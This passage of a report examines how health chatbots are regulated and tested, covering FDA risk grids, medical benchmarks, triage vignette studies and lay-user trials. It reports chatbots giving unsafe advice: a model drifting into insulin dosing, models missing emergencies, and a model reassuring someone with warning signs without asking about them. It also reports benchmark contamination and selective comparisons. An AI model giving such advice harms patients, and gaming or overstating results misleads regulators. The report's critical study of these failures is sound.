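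| Example | Independence | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a user to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash | Directs action | Towards the limited end |
| Telling a user whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department | Directs action | Towards the severe end |
| Telling a user how to change their basal (long-acting) insulin dose | Directs action | Towards the severe end |
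| Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat with no clinician involved | Fully autonomous | Lower than for starting a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke |

Advice about chest pain or insulin ranks high for harm even though the software only produces text. The antibiotic example specifies a "confirmed" infection, so the diagnosis has already been made. A chatbot that prescribed antibiotics based on a patient's description of a sore throat would also be making the diagnosis, and its developer would need evidence for that too.

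Chest pain advice can do harm by being too urgent or not urgent enough. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA is considering the delays that too little urgency causes and the unnecessary care, anxiety and gradual loss of trust that come from too much. So a developer can't make a chatbot safe by having it send everyone to hospital.

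Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm, which together make up risk in the ISO 14971 standard for medical devices. With less oversight, a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. The comparison is useful, but the software's independence is only a rough guide to the probability of harm because it leaves out how often the software is wrong. Autonomous software that errs once in 100,000 cases could be safer than advice that errs once in ten. The grid is therefore better for deciding how much evidence to require before anyone knows the error rate. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not yet matched the grid's regions to amounts of evidence.

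Developers may also disagree about where their products belong. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risk. The triage column in the IMDRF grid shows how a company could do this by removing the name of the disease from an answer but keeping the advice, which would move the product down a category.

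### Disclaimers and the patient's ability to check

Many chatbots end their answers with "talk to your doctor". Hall Render reports the FDA's view that this may not make directive advice less directive, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take four extra units of insulin tonight and to talk to their doctor, but the user's appointment is next week. The disclaimer makes a difference only if the user waits to talk to the doctor before taking the extra insulin, so a developer who relies on the disclaimer has to show that users wait.

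Telling a patient to talk to their doctor is sometimes dangerous advice. Someone with crushing chest pain, for example, needs an ambulance rather than an appointment.

The FDA treats answers as more directive as they become more specific and personal, so an answer can be directive without words such as "should" or "recommend". For example, "People with your potassium level and kidney disease usually go to hospital the same day" contains no instruction, but most readers would take it as one.

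The FDA is also considering whether to treat patient-facing functions as riskier because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. The same concern applies to professionals when they can't check an output. Crowell & Moring note that the FDA may therefore rank measurement and laboratory-test functions as higher risk, even when they only report a number.

According to Innolitics, functions used by patients may move up the severity-of-harm axis. But a patient's inability to check an answer mainly makes an error more likely to reach them. An overdose is just as toxic whether a patient or a clinician chose it, so on Lenz's reading the adjustment belongs on the other axis. The distinction affects what evidence to require, because researchers can measure how often lay users and clinicians each act on a wrong answer.

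The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to presuming that a tool is riskier just because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The contrast is fair, because in the first case a clinician decides on treatment after the tool is used. But the contrast supports a lower risk rating only if the patient does wait for the appointment, which the developer can also test.

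### How a conversation drifts into advice

A chatbot can begin with general information and end with personal instructions. For example, a user might ask what basal insulin does and get a textbook answer. The user then says their blood sugar has been high every morning for a week, and the chatbot explains that this often means the basal dose is too low. When the user adds that they take 20 units, the chatbot replies that people commonly increase the dose by two units every three days until their morning readings come down.

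No single reply looks like a prescription, but the user now has a new dose of 22 units. The user has been waking up sweaty at night, which can be a sign that their blood sugar is already falling too low, but they didn't mention it and the chatbot didn't ask about it.

A tester who scored only the first answer would have classed this chatbot as non-directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's concern about conversations that become more directive as they go on, and Innolitics reports that the agency would assess the courses such conversations could realistically take. The developer's claim therefore has to cover the most directive advice the chatbot gives in ordinary conversations. If the claim excludes insulin doses, the developer has to show that the chatbot still declines to give one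 after ten minutes of sympathetic questions.

### The dispute over comparators

The same result can look good or poor depending on what it is compared with. Suppose 70% of people who use a chatbot choose the right level of care, as do 62% of those who use web search and 80% of those who phone a doctor. A company that reported only one of these comparisons could mislead people without stating anything false.

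The best clinician is the most demanding comparator. The strongest reason for choosing it is that a popular model's blind spot can affect everyone who asks the same question, whereas one doctor's affects only that doctor's patients. But few patients have access to the best clinician. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, committee member Ami Bhatt said that US care generally does not meet the gold standard of clinical guidelines, according to a press report reposted by Awesome Capital (2024). If a chatbot had to match the best clinician, regulators could keep out a product that would be better than the care most people get.

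Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA suggests comparing performance with a median clinician or with the consensus of a qualified panel. The median clinician is closer to what a patient would get from an ordinary appointment, so this comparator suits a chatbot that replaces an appointment. The FDA's suggestion leaves open whether the clinician should be a generalist or a specialist. The comparison also depends on what the clinician is allowed to do. Doctors who can only read a typed description cannot examine the patient or order a test, so a chatbot that matches them under those conditions has not matched an appointment.

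Web search is the most suitable comparator when the user would otherwise have searched the web. A large share of ChatGPT's health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which suggests that this is common but doesn't show what those users would have done otherwise. Search is a low standard, and it is changing because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links. Researchers need to record what the search group saw, or they may unknowingly compare one language model with another.

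For people who can't afford a doctor or live far from one, the alternative may be no care at all, so even a mediocre adviser could do them a lot of good. At an FDA advisory meeting reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a speaker argued that technology must reach the people who live furthest from health facilities. But people without care still have to decide whether to wait, ask a relative or drive two hours to hospital, and bad advice can make any of those choices worse. A company could also use a favourable comparison with no care to sell its product to people who have a doctor, and who might then skip an appointment that would have served them better.

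The fairest comparison is with what the intended users would otherwise do. If some would call a doctor and others would do nothing, researchers should report the results for each group separately. An expert panel is useful for deciding which answers were right, rather than as the comparator, and can mark the choices of chatbot users and web searchers by the same standard.

### From "helps with your health" to a testable claim

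A first revision might be "helps adults decide how urgently they need care". This specifies the users and the decision, but not the setting, the supervision or the comparator. It also covers every symptom, including chest pain, so it falls in Category III of the IMDRF grid and near the severe end of the FDA's. Limiting the claim to rashes would lower the risk rating, but only if the chatbot reliably directs people with chest pain elsewhere.

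A testable version for adults with any new symptom could read:

> Among adults in the United States who are at home with a symptom that began in the past week, those who use version 3 of the chatbot in English, with no clinician checking its answers, seek the right level of care more often than similar adults who use web search. Among those with an emergency, the share who wait to seek care is at most 5 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with web search.

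The developer also has to define "the right level of care" before the test. For example, doctors who don't know which tool each person used could decide whether that person needed emergency care, an appointment within a day, a routine appointment or self-care. The claim needs its second sentence because better advice about colds could raise the overall score even if more people with heart attacks stayed at home. If both sentences proved true, the evidence would still reach only level 4 of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme.

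The 5-point margin largely determines the size of the study. If 20% of people with emergencies wait in both groups, researchers need about 1,000 emergencies per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than 5 points, at the usual one-sided 2.5% significance level. If 2% of users have an emergency, each group needs about 50,000 users. A 10-point margin would cut the number to about 12,500 per group, but the developer would have to defend a claim that allows up to 10 more people in every 100 with an emergency to wait.

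Recruiting patients in emergency departments would be much cheaper, since far more of them have emergencies. But those patients have already made the decision the chatbot is supposed to help with, which is whether to seek care.

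## Testing the model without patients

A study with 50,000 users in each group is slow and expensive, so developers start by testing the model alone. They give it exam questions, conversations or written cases and compare its answers with ones doctors approve. These tests take days instead of years and put nobody at risk. They reach at most level 2 of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme, because no patient reads the answers. A bad result can be enough to reject a model, but a good one is much harder to interpret.

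### Licensing-exam questions

MedQA is a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model reads a short case and picks an option, which a program checks against the answer key. The test is cheap to run, and scoring it requires no human judgement.

Leading models now score close to the maximum on such tests, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues note in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), so the tests can hardly distinguish a good model from a better one. A low score would still be a reason to reject a model.

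A high score may not reflect medical knowledge, because the questions may have leaked into the model's training data. Companies rarely disclose that data, so outsiders can't easily check. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) reports that the scores of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4% when researchers made subtle changes to a popular programming benchmark. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, but a drop this large suggests that many models were overfitted to the original questions. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that models do well on exam questions about medical images even without the images.

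Multiple-choice exams also reward guessing. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 70% on average. A patient sees no list of options and can't tell which answers are guesses.

### HealthBench and physicians' rubrics

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which is closer to what patients do. The model being tested writes the next reply in each of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, each worth positive or negative points, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). The Decoder reported that the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and whether the reply follows instructions. A second language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each reply meets.

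A high total score can hide a dangerous answer. In an invented example, a user describes crushing chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for sending them to an emergency department and 5 points each for five other things, such as plain language and a list of possible causes. A reply that does everything except send the user to the emergency department gets 25 of 35 points, or 71%. That is higher than GPT-5's average of 67.2% on the full benchmark in OpenAI's 2025 results.

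Those results also show that part of HealthBench is nearly saturated. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated, the older GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-5 scored 95.7%. A smaller version of GPT-5 did slightly better than the full one. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored zero and GPT-5 scored 46.2%. If a developer reports a "HealthBench" score without naming the version, the score could therefore mean very different things.

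Average scores also hide a model's bad answers, and each user usually sees only one answer. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than the average, and models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing facts. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but to show that, a developer has to report the worst of several answers to the same question.

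In April 2026, OpenAI published results on a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests conversations with clinicians. The Decoder reported these scores:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and web access. About a third of the conversations came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, so the models did not win on easy material. But OpenAI built the benchmark and ran its own models on it. The physicians also had to write a single reply that a rubric would score item by item, which is unlike their normal work.

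OpenAI has also reported a comparison without a points system. In June 2026, it said that a panel of physicians had rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above replies from other physicians. The panel found that the model missed fewer red flags and more often asked for context it needed. Physicians' approval is still a surrogate measure, though, and people using chatbots in the Oxford trial were much less accurate than the chatbots were on their own.

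### Language models as judges

Physicians can't read every reply to 5,000 conversations each time a company updates its model, so most of these benchmarks use a language model to grade the replies. OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against physicians' with a measure called macro-F1, which is 1 when the grader matches the physicians on every criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 replies and got 0.707.

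Physicians score no higher than these seemingly low figures when compared with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) used the same data to test another grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, while individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues.

A model grader can agree with physicians about as well as another physician does and still distort the results, because it applies the same biases to every reply. Among several physicians, one's strictness partly cancels out another's leniency. *MeditronFO* reports that changing the grader from GPT-4.1 to Gemma lowered the tested model's score by 6.4 points on HealthBench Consensus but raised it on the full benchmark. It concludes that no single correction could make the two graders' scores comparable. The 1.1-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on HealthBench Professional is much smaller than that 6.4-point change.

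Garcia and colleagues list other known biases. Model judges tend to score longer answers and answers from their own model higher, and the order in which two answers are presented can affect which one they choose. McKinney and colleagues recommend using the same judge throughout a study, choosing one from a different family than the models under test, and having people check a sample of its decisions. The human check is the most important of these steps for safety, and it should focus on emergencies, because a judge that rates tone and completeness correctly but urgency incorrectly could still show good overall agreement.

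### NOHARM and the harm from missing advice

NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures how much damage a model's advice could do. The researchers started with written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. They kept 100 cases from 10 specialties. For each case, specialists and other physicians rated the benefit and harm of a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug. The model being tested writes a plan, and a grading model matches the plan to the list.

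A plan can fail by including a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one. In tests of 20 recent language models and four specialised clinical tools, an error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action had put it in the most serious category. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a test that looked only for false or dangerous statements would have missed.

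The researchers also scored a plan of doing nothing. It carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. Withholding advice can therefore hurt people too. But these patients already had a doctor, who was asking for help with a difficult problem, so the figure doesn't show what would happen to a person at home who did not consult a chatbot.

Some of the omissions may be less serious than they look, because the strict grading model often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. A doctor would probably fill in such a gap, but a patient might not, so strict grading may suit patient-facing advice better than the clinical use the researchers intended. The questions are less suited to testing patient-facing advice, because doctors wrote them.

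NOHARM handles leaked questions better than most benchmarks. The researchers published some cases and kept the rest private. To see how leaked cases would affect scores, they had two models memorise the public ones. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems being evaluated showed this pattern.

The ranking of systems still depends on the benchmark. The specialised clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, beat general-purpose models on NOHARM. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026) reported the opposite on public benchmarks. Both studies may be right about their own tasks, so a buyer should look for results on the task the product will perform.

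Results may also differ between a model and the product built on it. Most researchers send questions straight to the model through a programming interface. When Wu and colleagues typed a subset of cases into the products by hand, the products scored lower than the models in every available comparison. The dates of the tests differed, which may explain part of the gap.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

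Triage vignettes are the closest of these tests to the decision that matters most for patients, and the best-known example is Mount Sinai's study of ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs or lab results. Three physicians chose the correct answer from four levels:

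- A: stay at home.
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to the emergency department now.

For half of the 60 vignettes, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The team put each vignette to ChatGPT Health 16 times, for 960 prompts in total, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. In each prompt, they told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first.

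Only four vignettes had D as the sole correct answer. They described an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without measurements. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of the 64 responses to these vignettes, the 52% reported in the news. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33.

After a peer reviewer pointed out that the study contained few emergencies, the team tested stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection. ChatGPT Health answered D in all 128 responses, so none were under-triaged. Adding these to the original 64 responses would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies when patients use it.

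An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users then had access while work on safety continued.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They began with an asthma case of their own and asked five models to answer it 25 times with a single letter and 25 times in ordinary writing. When answering with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. All three recommended it in all 25 written answers. Two Claude models were right every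 time in both formats.

This seemed to show that the forced letter had caused the failures, and an early version of the paper argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The researchers then ran a more faithful replication, with all 60 original vignettes and six models, and withdrew that general claim. The models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time with the original prompt. They did slightly worse, at 78.7%, when the researchers rewrote the vignettes in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely. They did best, at 84.4%, with the patient's wording and a forced letter.

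The format made a much larger difference on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many responses were under-triaged. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and a range means their judgments differed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six other models, original prompt | Six other models, patient's wording, free text | Six other models, patient's wording, forced letter |
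|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| DKA with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-text answers to the symptoms-only DKA vignette show that many of these "failures" came from how the judges scored conditional advice. The models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to see someone today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often marked this as C. Many doctors would probably consider it good advice for someone with a meter at home.

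Fraile Navarro and colleagues are therefore right that nobody should quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. Their results also weaken Ramaswamy and colleagues' argument that real users would probably get no better advice because they describe their symptoms less clearly. In the replication, patient-style wording reduced the models' performance only when combined with free-text answers, and the scoring may have caused part of that drop.

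But the format doesn't explain everything. On the asthma vignette with measurements, all six models chose D every time with the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16 responses. The patient had low oxygen and signs of tiring lungs after four doses from an inhaler. In several replies, ChatGPT Health took comfort from the fact that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The product appears to have been running on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, so the likeliest explanation is that it was simply worse at this case than the models in the replication. (The physician who audited the replication did not think that D was the only defensible answer for the asthma cases. That is one doctor's opinion against three, but it shows that the answer key is open to dispute.)

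Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding about suicide also still holds, because it doesn't depend on converting a prose answer into a single letter. They tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and a banner with a crisis line appeared for only four. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no lab results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, although the lab results had no bearing on the danger. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the banner.

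OpenAI's point about follow-up questions also has some support. In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care conditional on information the model did not yet have, and 37% included a question for the patient. But nobody answered those questions, so the replication can't show whether the conversations would have ended safely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose giving the "patient" a fixed script of replies and scoring the advice at the end. This would be a fair test of OpenAI's claim and relatively inexpensive to run.

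### Why 64 responses are not 64 cases

The 64 emergency responses, 33 of them wrong, came from four vignettes, and responses to the same vignette tended to agree. Once ChatGPT Health had sent the first few versions of the asthma patient to a doctor within 48 hours, the next version added little information. One of the study's reviewers made this point about all 960 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 39% to 64% if the responses had come from 64 different emergencies.

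Statisticians measure the similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is about 0 if responses to the same vignette are no more alike than responses to different vignettes, and 1 if every vignette always gets the same response and all the variation is between vignettes. The number of independent cases that would carry the same information is roughly:

effective number of cases = responses ÷ [1 + (responses per vignette − 1) × ρ]

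The error counts of 13, 15, 5 and 0 out of 16 give a ρ of about 0.62, so the effective sample size is 64 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six. Even six is too high, because the four vignettes cover only two diseases. If we treat each vignette's error rate as a single observation, the 95% interval covers every value from 0% to 100%.

A better analysis accounts for this clustering when calculating the interval. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 of which were emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5%. Treating the responses as independent would give an interval of about 4% to 8%. The paper allowed for the repeated use of the same vignettes and chatbots, and reported an interval of 1.8% to 15.9%, about three times as wide.

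The chatbots rarely missed emergencies, but they overstated the urgency of many other cases. Of the 786 wrong answers in the whole study, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots were right about only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. A developer who reported only the missed emergencies would make the chatbots look much better at triage than they are.

Repeated runs are still worth doing because they help show whether a model's errors are spread across all cases or concentrated in a few. Two models can both be right 95% of the time, even if one fails on every case once in 20 attempts and the other always fails on the same 5% of cases. The second model's developer may be able to find and fix the cause of those failures. To tell the two models apart, testers need many cases and several runs of each, and should report the number of cases as the sample size.

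### Rewording, subgroups and guessing

Patients describe the same illness in many ways, so testers should check that medically irrelevant changes to a description don't alter the advice. For each NOHARM case, specialists chose 10 changes, such as an extra item in the medical history, that should not have affected the recommendations. Every model did worse on the altered cases. In the ChatGPT Health study, the share of borderline responses that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a remark was added that friends or family had played down the symptoms.

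Rewording a case without changing its meaning is hard. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the 60 vignettes in a patient's voice, with instructions not to add or remove any facts. A physician then found that eight of the rewrites had changed the content or the urgency. Without this check, the researchers would have counted the models' responses to real differences as faults.

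Subgroup results need even more care, because each group contains only part of the sample. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference by race. Among the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds for white patients. The researchers warn that the lack of a significant difference does not demonstrate equal treatment. To claim that a chatbot works equally well for different groups, a developer has to plan a test large enough to show it and include groups that these studies left out, such as people who write in other languages.

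Testers also need to know whether a model can flag answers that are likely to be wrong. So far, asking models how confident they are has not helped much. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared among responses to the same vignette. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 missed emergencies.

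A more useful test is to leave out a fact that the decision depends on. For example, a tester could describe a person with diabetes who is thirsty and nauseous, and give the glucose reading only if the model asks for it. The model passes if it asks for the reading or gives advice that is safe whatever the reading is. It fails if it reassures the person without first getting the reading.

### The rule of three

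Suppose a model handles every emergency in a test correctly. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, since the test may have missed the cases it gets wrong. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

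By the rule of three, a tester who finds no failures in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases with no failures. One failure in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule shows how little most triage tests can establish about rare failures. A chatbot that got all 28 emergencies in the psychiatric study right could still miss about one in ten. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses to classic emergencies seem to put its failure rate below 2.3%, but they came from only eight vignettes. If the 16 versions of each vignette count as one case, the limit is 31%. (The exact formula is needed here, because 3 ÷ n is too rough for such small numbers.)

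The cases also have to represent the emergencies users will bring to the model. Developers could draw cases at random from real conversations, with users' permission, and have physicians who haven't seen the model's answers decide which ones were emergencies. If 2% of conversations involve an emergency, the physicians would have to review about 15,000 conversations to find 300 emergencies.

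## Testing with lay users and supervised patients

Even a test with 300 well-chosen emergencies leaves out the person who has to describe the emergency and decide what to do about it. So researchers also have to test the chatbot with lay users. They can begin with invented illnesses, which put nobody at risk, and then move on to people with real symptoms while a doctor supervises.

### The Oxford trial

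The best-known study with invented illnesses is the Oxford trial, published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they were the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care on a five-step scale, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and naming any of these counted as correct.

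The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
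|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

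The chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, though the paper's abstract describes them as no better on either measure. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of the control group did so. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care. About 43% of those answers were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

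In a blunter public summary, Bean and colleagues wrote that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with chatbots. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for choosing where to seek care, which matters more for safety. It also doesn't show that chatbots and search are equally good for that choice. With 600 responses in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

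The control group also had an unusually good alternative in the NHS website, which is free and describes the same services that participants had to choose between. A chatbot might compare better in a country where a search for symptoms mostly turns up advertising and forums.

The models were also poor at judging urgency on their own. Averaged across the three, they picked the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases. Better conversations could have greatly improved how well participants named conditions, but improving their choice of care also required a better model.

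### What went wrong in the conversations

The models' responses included a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they were given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their own answers, so they left it out after at least half of the conversations in which the model had suggested one.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three details pointed to gallstones.

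Doctors deal with this by taking a history, which means asking the patient a series of questions about the illness. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that relies on the patient to volunteer the right facts misses much of that information.

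The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line, although the participants lived in the UK.

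The most worrying example involved two people given the scenario about bleeding around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is one of the main warning signs of this kind of bleeding. There was therefore some reason for the advice to differ, although Bean and colleagues present it as an inconsistent response to similar messages. The model's mistake was to reassure the first person without asking how the headache had started.

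Participants also had trouble using the answers they got. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited the information the model could give. Two appeared to trust the answer because the model seemed human-like or confident. In one conversation about kidney stones, though, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first and the participant led it back to the right answer.

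### Why simulated users did not predict these failures

Recruiting 1,298 people takes time, so developers often use a second language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues tested this method by telling GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, giving it one of the ten scenarios and having it consult each of the three models. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Both rates were well above those of the real participants.

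The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard, so developers could not correct its optimism by subtracting the same amount from every score. For naming conditions, the simulated scores had no relationship to the real ones. For choosing the level of care, the relationship was weak. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. The simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none, whereas real people given the same facts varied widely.

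Models' scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well users did. The researchers picked 236 questions from the MedQA benchmark that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

Simulated patients are still useful for finding obvious faults before real people see the product. If a chatbot misses a heart attack even when a cooperative simulated patient describes every symptom, its developer doesn't need to recruit real people to find the problem. Developers could probably make simulated patients more realistic by having them forget facts or ignore advice, but they would have to study real people to learn how often this happens.

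### Superseded models, invented illnesses and paid participants

The Oxford trial's age is an obvious limitation, because participants used its three models between August and October 2024 and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

Repeating the trial with current models would answer this objection directly. Current models have more medical knowledge than GPT-4o did, but the closest recent evidence, which comes from tests without users, suggests that one of the main weaknesses remains: many of them still answer too early. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and similar sources so that each unfolds a piece at a time, as a patient might tell it. It tested 11 models at 269 held-out points in these conversations,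 where the model could either recommend a level of care or ask for more information. When asking was the right choice, the models asked only 33.5% of the time, even with a short prompt about the task. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, most free-text answers also contained no questions for the patient.

Another trial with lay users had a similar result to the Oxford trial. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues had people judge how urgently a case needed care before and after using a tool. Accuracy barely changed with a language model (54.8% before and 54.2% after), but it rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a good symptom-assessment app, which leads the user through a set of questions. Lay users can therefore benefit from software advice about urgency, and how the software collects the facts may matter more than how much medical knowledge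 it contains.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a much larger trial that would give a more precise answer. The trial randomly assigned 6,360 people to use a language model or ordinary web search for a set of written cases. It finished in July 2025, so its model is newer than those in the Oxford trial but already more than a year old.

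The objection about invented illnesses is harder to assess because they could have made participants do better or worse than real patients would. Participants had a written description of their symptoms, which real patients don't, and could have copied all of it into the chat. But they couldn't feel the pain, so they couldn't answer a question that the scenario didn't cover. They also had no reason to be frightened, and fear might make a real patient describe symptoms either more carefully or less carefully.

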